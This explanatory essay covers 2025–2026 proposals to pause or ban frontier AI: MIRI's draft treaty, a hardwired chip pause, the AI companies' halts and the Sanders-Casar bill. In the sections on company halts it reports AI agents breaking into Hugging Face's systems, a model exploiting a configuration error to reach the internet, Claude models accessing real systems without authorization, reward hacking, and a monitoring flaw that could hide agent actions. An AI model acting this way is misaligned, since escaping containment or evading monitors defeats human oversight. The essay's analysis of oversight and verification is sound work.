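Someone with enough chips can get far more out of the same model. The benefit is smaller when the user cannot easily tell a right answer from a wrong one, or when the attempts all fail for the same reason. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that such methods can greatly change how risky a model is without more training compute, whereas distillation and post-training require some.

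By 2026 Hooker's criticism was therefore more convincing for models below the thresholds than for those above them. Developers also apply reasoning methods to their largest models, so a high compute total is still a good reason to examine a model closely, but a low total is a much weaker reason to leave one alone. The same developments make a pause on training less effective, because even if every company had stopped at GPT-4 in 2023, users could have made the existing models more capable by spending more on inference.

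## Draft international bans on large training runs and AI research, 2025 to 2026

The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement proposing a prohibition on developing superintelligence until most scientists agreed that developers would keep it safe and under control, and until the public strongly supported going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including researchers and public figures.

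The first condition concerns risk, so evidence could in principle meet it. The second gives the public a veto even after scientists are satisfied, much as the 2019 proposal on heritable gene editing required broad agreement among a country's citizens. That proposal let each country decide for itself, but a superintelligence built in one country could affect all the others. The statement didn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met. It also defined the banned research by its outcome, so a company could keep training larger models and claim, perhaps sincerely, that none would be superintelligent.

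### A treaty with numbers in it

A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, worked out what a worldwide prohibition might require. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China and supply a draft text. They define ASI as AI so far beyond humans that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test a model against that definition, so the draft adds a presumption that any unauthorized AI development exceeding its limits is an attempt to build ASI. In practice, the limits define the class:

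| Training compute | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Only with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

The draft requires a review of each training project between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer must give the coalition's technical body access to its code and training data, and may use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing. The technical body can exempt work it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

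These limits are low enough that training DeepSeek-V3 took 3.3 times the permitted maximum, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above it. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training. They set the maximum below the level at which they expected danger, leaving some room for better algorithms. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a limit below what countries already have.

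People could keep using existing models, many of which anyone can download. The limit on post-training is meant to stop developers from improving those models much, and DeepSeek's R1 shows that the limit is close to current practice. Turning V3 into R1 took 5% of the chip-hours used to train V3. If each chip-hour involved the same amount of computation, that was about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which the draft would have forbidden. If the chips did only half as much computation per hour, inspectors could have approved it.

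The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest ending it once alignment research (the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) has a long record of success and experts agree that its methods work. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI further.

### Sixteen chips

To enforce a limit on training, the coalition has to know where the AI chips are. The draft therefore forbids anyone to keep chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would be affected. Running at half their top speed in the 8-bit arithmetic that some developers use for training, they perform

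16 × 1.98 × 10^15 × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that rate they reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years, so the chip limit slows an illegal training run but does not prevent it.

Countries would have 120 days to register larger clusters and bring them under monitoring. Big data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips and probably one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100, which is well above their limit of 16.

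### Banning the research itself

If a treaty limited only computation, better methods would keep producing more capable models within the limit. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but see no way to prevent ASI without one. Article VIII of their draft restricts four kinds of research:

1. Better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly increase its capabilities or greatly reduce the computation it needs.
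2. Ways to spread training over many sites or otherwise get around the limits.
3. Advances in manufacturing AI chips or their components.
4. Designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on a specific application, such as drug discovery, remains free as long as it does not advance general abilities toward ASI.

The coalition's technical body would sort restricted research into controlled and prohibited work. Scientists could continue controlled work if they let the authorities monitor and review it, but they would have to stop prohibited work. The draft leaves open which topics belong in which group, and the technical body could later change the boundary between the groups unless the United States or China objected.

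Countries would also have to refrain from assisting prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. The bans on recombinant DNA, cloning and gain-of-function research did not go this far. During the 2014 funding pause, a virologist could still explain the ferret experiments to her students. Scher and colleagues cite the American "born secret" rule for nuclear weapons data as a precedent, though a similar rule for AI would face free-speech objections.

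Article IX describes how to check that people obey the research restrictions. Each country would have an agency that stays in contact with researchers working near the boundary of what is allowed, punishes violations, and provides a secure way to report forbidden discoveries made by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research and keep track of where they work. They could also place auditors in organizations such as former AI companies. The employment checks have a precedent in the International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs.

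Scher and colleagues consider such checks feasible because they estimate that only about 5,000 researchers work at the leading AI companies and a few hundred of them are probably essential. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge. The checks are most likely to work if progress depends on those few hundred researchers.

### Scope, cost and state power

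The boundary between general and application-specific research is hard to draw in advance. Scher and colleagues give the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an example of a sudden advance. By one estimate, it cut the computation needed for a given result to about a seventh, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The Google researchers who introduced it in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, so an official reading their plans beforehand might well have classified the project as application-specific. To catch similar advances, officials would have to interpret "general" so broadly that they also restricted much of applied machine learning.

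The ban could also restrict some of the safety research it is meant to allow time for. Training models on human ratings of their answers, for example, began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots useful enough to sell. A similar discovery today might fall into the first restricted category. The ban on better chips would also do harm outside AI research, because efficient chips save electricity. Scher and colleagues object to efficient chips partly because they would make a data center easier to hide.

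They also acknowledge that a government could abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that without a treaty, a private company might build superintelligence, which could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in the world. This is a good answer for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is far off would be accepting certain surveillance now for protection from a distant danger.

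Article XII gives member states a more dangerous power, which is to sabotage or destroy the hardware as a last resort if there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build ASI. A state may do this even if it belongs to a different alliance from the other members or disagrees with their assessment of the evidence. This risks the unilateralist's curse, since the most alarmed government is the most likely to attack, even when it is wrong.

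Others want a much narrower policy. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether even slowing AI would do more good than harm, and warn against creating a regulatory system that somebody is likely to misuse. They would first define when automated AI research becomes seriously dangerous. If AI systems reached that point, the government would give companies incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research. This would impose a far smaller burden than the MIRI draft, but it would work only if somebody recognized the danger in time, and Scher and colleagues doubt anyone can.

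### How quickly a threshold erodes

Suppose that a certain capability takes 10^24 FLOP today and that better methods divide the required computation by r every year. After t years the capability takes 10^24 / r^t FLOP. It reaches 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the MIRI draft requires no monitoring, when r^t = 100. Hence:

t = ln 100 / ln r

Scher and colleagues use r = 3, from a 2024 study of past progress. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a range of 3 to 60, based on work published from 2024 to 2026. The table includes two values in between and shows how long a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would take to escape monitoring.

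| Yearly reduction factor (r) | From 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP | From 10^26 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |
| 60 | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |

The second column is less alarming than it looks, because people can already download models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. The third column matters more, because it covers capabilities the treaty is supposed to prevent.

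These figures assume that research continues as before, which Article VIII would prevent. If a research ban cut r from 3 to 1.5, a 100-fold reduction would take 11 years instead of four. The calculation also assumes that methods developed for large models work as well for small ones, which may not be true. On the other hand, progress can come in jumps, as it did with the transformer, and a jump would leave inspectors little time to adjust.

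The coalition could lower its limits as methods improved, but at r = 3, the limit of 16 unmonitored chips would have to fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor consumer computers. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether this is possible and think it would be wrong in any case.

Lowering a limit is also politically difficult. The head of the technical body can lower it alone in an urgent case, but only for 30 days. After that, both the United States and China must agree.

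### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks whether governments that see no need to restrain AI now could still do so later. He assumes a system much like the one in the MIRI draft, and governments that want to be highly confident their rivals are complying. He argues that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but can run on a few, so once somebody has trained a dangerous model, inspectors would have to monitor even small clusters.

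Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because its owner could not prove that no copies remained. The leading downloadable models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and developers routinely save many copies during training. Barnett therefore wants governments to stop anyone from training dangerous models. His broad definition of "dangerous" includes models that are harmless themselves but could help develop a harmful one or become harmful after further training.

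He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and classifies them by how hard they would be to reverse:

| Reversibility | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; creating or releasing a dangerous model |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; training spread over many sites; society's dependence on AI |
| Reversible | AI companies' political influence; countries' refusal to accept inspections |

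Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or which model will be the first that can do AI research without people. Barnett therefore recommends acting early. His proposals include building location tracking into new chips, limiting exports of chip-making equipment, and starting talks between the United States and China. This is a good argument for light precautions but a weaker one for burdensome ones, because somebody could use the same uncertainty to justify acting at any time.

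Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encourage them to rent computing power from large cloud companies, so that the chips stay in a few places that are easy to monitor. This proposal works against another of his aims, because some of those companies also develop frontier models, and he lists their growing political influence as a threat.

### A pause built into the chips

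In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper on a "hardwired pause", in which chip makers would stop producing chips that can train frontier models, perhaps for ten years. They would make inference-only chips instead, so people could keep using approved models while the older chips were gradually retired.

An inference-only chip would restrict operations that training requires but inference does not. Some chips could have an approved model's parameters built into their circuits, where nobody could change them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, three Berkeley professors who helped write the working paper, explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such chips already exist but are a poor investment because a better model soon comes out. A pause on new models would solve that problem. They also suggest internationally governed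 "scientific preserves" where researchers could still use training chips for declared projects.

The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify what the other is doing, and that any violation worth worrying about would be enormous. The statistician Fithian estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. A country would have trouble hiding a project that size by claiming to use the chips for something else.

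That assumption becomes less reliable over ten years. If the computation needed for a given capability kept falling threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 3^10, or about 59,000. A country could then match Astra in the same number of months with about two chips. Even a model that needed ten times as much computation would take only about 17. For a violator to still need 1,000 chips after ten years, the computation could fall by at most a factor of 100, which means r could not exceed

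100^(1/10) ≈ 1.6.

This is far below the lowest estimate Barnett cites. Algorithmic progress would probably slow during the pause, because researchers use training chips to test their ideas. But a ten-year pause seems to require a large slowdown in that progress as well as control of the hardware. The professors expect the pause to last "a decade or more", depending partly on how quickly training becomes more efficient.

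In the early years, the pause would also depend on monitoring the training chips that already exist. In Mint, the professors warn that the plan may fail without a complete enough count of these chips. They add that policymakers could lose patience, and that the current developers might become monopolists because nobody could train a competing frontier model.

Somebody might also learn to train models on inference hardware. Methods already exist that adjust a model without a backward pass, although they are generally much less efficient. They would not work on parameters fixed in a circuit, but they could work on more flexible inference chips. The MIRI draft covers such methods by defining a training run to include any learning method.

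### What inspectors can check

New chips are the easiest thing to monitor because so few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all advanced processors. Governments could therefore stop production if they had to. Building a secret factory for frontier chips is not currently feasible.

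It is harder to check what a chip is doing. Training requires chips to exchange much more data than inference does, so inspectors could in principle connect chips with cables too slow for training but fast enough for inference. But methods for training over slow connections are improving. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. Nobody has published an analysis of how slow the connections would have to be to prevent frontier training without blocking other scientific computing.

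Monitoring devices inside the chips could help, but Scher and colleagues expect that devices a hostile government could not easily defeat would take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to work inside the data centers, and any chips they could not check would have to be switched off, which would also end the permitted uses of AI that the treaty is designed to preserve.

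AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that governments start with a simpler method, stationing American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading AI companies, where they could read internal messages and work records. This would make it hard for a known company to hide a large training run, but it would not reveal a secret laboratory. It would also show each country how the other builds its best models, and both could use that knowledge to develop AI faster if the pause collapsed.

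A research ban is the hardest to verify because research needs less equipment. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers using software to scan all prompts to AI models on monitored chips, and the models' answers, for signs of forbidden research. But a country could do the research on a small secret cluster, then apply the results on larger, monitored computers. Reviewing the data and methods of approved training runs might expose this, but not if the training were also done in secret.

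Inspectors will also learn less from interviewing scientists as AI systems take over more of the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, it was not obvious to them that existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence. Fist and colleagues have since found empirical support for rapid progress toward fully automated AI research, though they are less sure how much it would speed up AI development. A government with fully automated AI research would need few human researchers who might talk to an inspector or become whistleblowers.

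### The problem of China

According to Scher and colleagues, a pause by the United States alone might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also puts China about six or seven months behind, but estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese companies could not follow American ones so closely. Chinese companies train on the output of American models, for example, and copy methods that have already worked, so they would have less to copy if American companies slowed down.

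ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate AI on its own without necessarily losing its lead. That is plausible for the policies it examines, which are limits on American companies' resources and delays in releasing models. But it does not show that the United States could stop for ten years and keep its lead, because Chinese companies would continue to advance after catching up, though perhaps more slowly.

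Fithian told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, which would make a large secret training project there difficult. But a ban on new training chips would make it harder for China to close that gap, and the United States would have to give up its technological lead, so each government could see a joint ban as a concession to the other.

Under the MIRI draft, a country that suspects another of cheating can request a short-notice inspection, but the coalition's Executive Council has to approve the request unanimously. This is a serious weakness because the council's first two members are the United States and China, and either could block an inspection of its own territory. The other country would then have to rely on its intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and routine monitoring of declared sites. Military data centers would be especially difficult to inspect, although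 Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

Neither government has agreed to slow AI through regulation, and Holliday told Nautilus that finding the political will might be the hardest part of the hardwired pause. Chinese observers also have reasons to question American motives. When the American AI company Anthropic called in June 2026 for leading laboratories to slow down or pause, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed to go public only days earlier, at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

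## AI companies' pledges and decisions to halt training, 2023 to 2026

Almost three years before it called for a joint slowdown, Anthropic promised to halt training on its own if its models became dangerous faster than it could make them safe. Such a conditional pledge names a capability and the safeguards that must be ready before a model acquires it. For example, a company might decide that, because someone might steal its model, it needs much better security before it has one that can guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It tests for that ability as it trains larger models. If a model shows the ability while the security is still inadequate, the company stops training more capable models until the security is ready.

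Such a pledge is a moratorium that starts only if the danger appears. Until then it requires little of a company, which may be why companies that ignored the 2023 open letter were willing to make one.

Anthropic pledged in 2023 to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. In 2025 OpenAI said it would "halt further development" and Meta said it would "stop development" if a model became too dangerous to operate without better safeguards. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quoted all three pledges in September 2026, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and complained that none of the companies had taken meaningful steps to back them up. That was too harsh by then, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training over the summer. But the pledges left the companies a lot of room. Read literally,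 "and/or" let Anthropic keep training larger models as long as it delayed their release, and each company judged for itself whether its safeguards were good enough.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*, acknowledged that these commitments were often vague and that companies marked them as preliminary. He defended them as early versions that companies could test and improve, since thorough research on the risks of AI might take decades. He suggested that critics look at how often companies revise their commitments and whether they eventually resolve the questions they left open. Repeated revision is a sensible way to develop a safety procedure, but it does little to bind a company, which will be most tempted to revise a promise when keeping it becomes expensive.

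### What Anthropic withdrew

In February 2026 Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy and dropped its promise to halt training unilaterally. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone would let less careful developers set the pace. The employee who led the rewrite also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The change did not break Anthropic's own rules, because the company had always reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. But many people had read the policy as a firm promise, and the employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

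Anthropic has replaced the promise with a list of safety goals, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a risk report published every three to six months. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company calls the goals ambitious but does not treat them as hard commitments. If its models become able to automate AI research, Anthropic commits only to pursuing the relevant goals. It concedes that missing them would "reflect poorly" on the company, so the main penalty is damage to its reputation.

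In *When AI builds itself*, the essay containing its June call for a slowdown, Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that everyone could verify. Anthropic could check the condition in its 2023 pledge by testing its own models and safeguards, but the new condition depends on rivals in several countries and on verification methods that nobody has built yet.

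Anthropic argues that a pause by one laboratory "accomplishes much less" because it mainly changes who leads. That is true of the race as a whole, but a company that stops alone at least avoids causing a disaster with its own next model, which was the danger Anthropic's 2023 promise addressed. *When AI builds itself* also states that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it, and who adjudicates. Later that summer, OpenAI and Anthropic each began pausing some of their work without waiting for anyone else.

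### OpenAI stops twice

Most of the training the companies paused was reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards. The model practices in "environments", simulated tasks with tools and a scoring rule. It may learn that cheating earns the reward more easily than doing the task, a problem known as reward hacking. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both named their training environments as one source of the trouble.

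In July 2026 OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On August 7 OpenAI also concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have hacking abilities at the level it calls Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives these as the reasons for three halts:

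- Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each workload before letting it resume.
- For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, while it secured the environments and extended its monitoring.
- It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. OpenAI later said that it had restarted this run on August 28.

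On August 18 OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of Astra workloads to more secure systems, and it was moving safety research first. It estimated that the new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitored. If the monitoring system flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they don't, Fortune says the activity is paused automatically, but OpenAI says staff are "expected to pause the activity", so a person still has to decide.

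In September OpenAI cited the two-week pause as proof that it acts on its promise to slow or stop work it cannot sufficiently safeguard. The claim is partly fair, since the company paused before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. But OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards were adequate before it began releasing Astra in early September.

Around September 20, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, along with evaluations and internal use that involved tools, and said it would restart only when it was confident in additional safeguards. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of the models on October 1. Before restarting, it had teams of agents try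 to escape from its research systems. Some reached the internet through flaws OpenAI had not known about. The company fixed those flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

OpenAI announced the restart on October 23, more than three weeks after it happened. The day before, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published results from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, which found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified this.

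The September incident casts doubt on OpenAI's judgment about when to restart training. The company considered its safeguards good enough to resume its largest run on August 28, but about three weeks later one of its models reached the internet. The model may not have come from that run, and OpenAI contained the incident. Still, an outside reviewer might have asked for the escape tests in August instead of September.

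### Anthropic stops training environments, then delays a model

On July 30 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during hacking tests, because an outside company's test environment was misconfigured. On August 4 the UK AI Security Institute reported that another model, Claude Mythos 5, had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes both disclosures and says the models ran without their usual safeguards against hacking so that testers could measure their abilities.

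Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly stopped its own tests. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks in the reinforcement learning environments it considered higher-risk. Most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by August 31, when Anthropic described the pause. OODA Loop reports that the remaining environments had to wait for a manual review or better monitoring tools.

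On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's next halt, which did not follow an accident. The company had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him as saying the delay was mainly to gain time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment. The delay will continue if he is not satisfied with the progress by January.

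During the delay, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work, in addition to the dozens it had already moved. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company has also repaired over 18,000 weaknesses in its own computer systems. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company has also postponed the general release of some advanced models. After training a model that advances its capabilities, it will wait 14 days before using that model to help develop more powerful ones, according to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

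Amodei does not regard any of this as a step toward a general pause. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This pledge is also conditional, but it includes no test for deciding when the condition holds. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi found no explanation of why Amodei thinks Anthropic would notice this in time, or why it would then stop.

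### Private moratoria

In most of these halts, a single company banned a whole class of its own training. OpenAI stopped one kind of training on all its latest models intended for deployment, without first assessing whether any particular run was safe. Anthropic did the same with a group of training environments. Both companies then resumed the work piece by piece, replacing the ban with review of individual projects, as had happened in biology. Anthropic's November delay is a borderline case because it postponed a stage of training but applied to only one planned model.

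In the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, scientists published a description of the experiments they wanted to stop, so any biologist could judge whether a colleague was complying. Outsiders cannot make that judgment about "higher-risk" environments, because only Anthropic knows which ones it put in that group. Like the companies, the influenza researchers who paused their work in 2012 decided for themselves when to resume, but they came from many laboratories and stopped together, and the US government was writing rules for their work in the meantime. OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of the same kinds of training in the same summer, but each followed its own schedule, and neither had any assurance that its rivals would do the same.

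None of these halts had the independent adjudicator that Anthropic's June standard called for. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the critical newsletter Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin. It still accepts the delay as real, because a similar statement appears in the document Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public, where a false claim would carry legal risk. Investors' legal protections therefore provide some verification of the safety measure, though only indirectly.

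### How much did the halts cost?

The halts are good evidence that AI companies can restrain themselves despite competition. Two leading companies stopped valuable work within weeks of finding a problem, and OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Amodei considers even six weeks substantial, because the top American companies are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, and between 12% and 23% of the lead over China. A delay also matters more than it did a year earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it was then. If the six-week delay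 stopped all progress, it would therefore set Anthropic back as much as a 12-week delay would have in 2025. The actual setback is less than that, because the smaller projects continue.

Other evidence suggests that companies sacrificed little by halting training. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on November 9, so the delay in pre-training did not interrupt its current sales. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, but this is weak evidence because the stock joined several widely followed indexes the same day, and funds that track them had to buy it. Tech Trenches also reports that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, which Amodei thought had probably lost the company much of a lead of several months. If so, delaying a finished product was a greater sacrifice than any of the known pauses in training.

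The halts that have ended lasted about as long as the companies needed to repair their systems. They show that a large developer can identify a class of training, stop it quickly and restart it in stages, which anyone designing a wider pause would need to know. They are much weaker evidence that a company would give up a capability for a year while its rivals continued. Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop alone because it thought stopping alone could make things worse. January will be a somewhat harder test, because if the safety work is unfinished by then, Anthropic will have to choose between losing more of its lead and lowering a standard that only its own staff can check.

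## Bills to prohibit or pause AI training in 2026

AI companies decided for themselves when to end their halts in 2026. On September 3, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced a bill that would give such decisions to the federal government and permanently ban some kinds of AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the Senate on September 23 as S. 5493. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it in the House a day later as H.R. 10538.

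### Two bans and a pause

The bill contains three prohibitions, each of which defines the forbidden work differently. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* and HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* describe them as follows:

| Prohibition | What it covers | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on artificial superintelligence | AI that surpasses humans in most fields, or that could destroy or disempower humanity | Only if Congress changes the law |
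| Ban on "precursor characteristics" | AI with listed dangerous abilities, such as evading a shutdown command | Only if Congress changes the law |
| Pause on advanced AI | Training, modifying or fine-tuning a system that took at least 10^25 operations to train; releasing such a system if it is not yet public | When a new department is fully staffed and has issued its safety rules |

According to HK01, the ban on superintelligence would prohibit owning or funding such a system as well as building one, so an investor could break the law without writing any code.

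After the pause, reviews of individual projects would replace it, as they did after several of the moratoria in biology. Companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing an advanced system, and would need its approval before releasing one, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The department could also order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. The two bans would remain in force after the pause.

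Company decision-makers, and people acting on their own, could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. That is twice the maximum in Britain's 2001 law on reproductive cloning, and the sponsors compare it to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who are not decision-makers would face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The government could also dissolve a company and seize its assets, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

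### From "match or exceed" to "exceeds"

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from early September, defined it as AI with abilities that "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and included AI that could easily be modified to have such abilities. The sponsors' announcement of September 23, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined it as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains".

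Many people use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for AI that equals human reasoning, and reserve "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses it. Because it included the word "match", the September 3 wording would have banned both. On the day Sanders and Casar published it, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, and Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as AGI. If he was right, the summary described a product that was already reaching customers. The later wording would cover Astra only if it surpassed people in most fields.

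Whether an existing model exceeds human performance in most fields depends on which people it is compared with. Leading models can already translate between more languages than a typical adult speaks, and can write computer programs that most adults could not. A prosecutor could plausibly argue that models on sale today meet the definition if "human" means a typical adult, but probably no existing model does if it means the best specialist in each field. The word "superintelligence" suggests the higher standard, but it would be safer for Congress to write the standard into the definition.

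"Most domains" also depends on how a regulator divides up human thought. Suppose one regulator lists ten fields, and a model surpasses people in only four of them, including mathematics and programming, so it doesn't qualify as a superintelligence. If another regulator splits mathematics and programming into four fields each, and the model surpasses people in all eight, it is ahead in ten of 16 fields, or 63%, and would count as a superintelligence.

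The other half of the definition, AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, avoids this counting but is harder to test. It is close to the definition in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which compensates for that difficulty with permanent limits on computation. In the Sanders-Casar bill, the compute threshold determines only what the pause covers, and the permanent ban depends on what the model can do. After the pause, the department would have to identify a future superintelligence from a company's plans or during training.

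### Abilities that existing models may already have

The ban on precursor characteristics is more likely to affect models already in use. Roll Call lists a model's ability to deceive humans, modify its own functions, and "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. HK01 adds evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds more advanced AI without people.

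Existing models have done some of this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests. The sponsors cite incidents like these as a reason for the bill. If one unauthorized attack is enough to show that a model has the forbidden ability, the ban would apply to these models as soon as it became law.

Some of these incidents happened with the usual safeguards switched off, so a company could argue that the version it sells refuses to attack anyone. But the model still has the ability, and if anyone can download it, a user may be able to remove the safeguards with some further training. A law based only on the released version's behavior would therefore miss much of the danger, while a law that ignored safeguards would cover many useful models whose developers had made them reasonably safe.

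Some of the listed abilities also come in degrees. A model that bluffs in a card game deceives a human, and a chemistry textbook gives a weapon designer a little help. Without a minimum level, "uplift" could cover almost any model that knows chemistry, while a very high minimum would exclude models until they were extremely dangerous. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* concludes that the bill would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. That seems right for the weaker ones, but the bill could still prohibit the leading models, which are the most likely to have the listed abilities.

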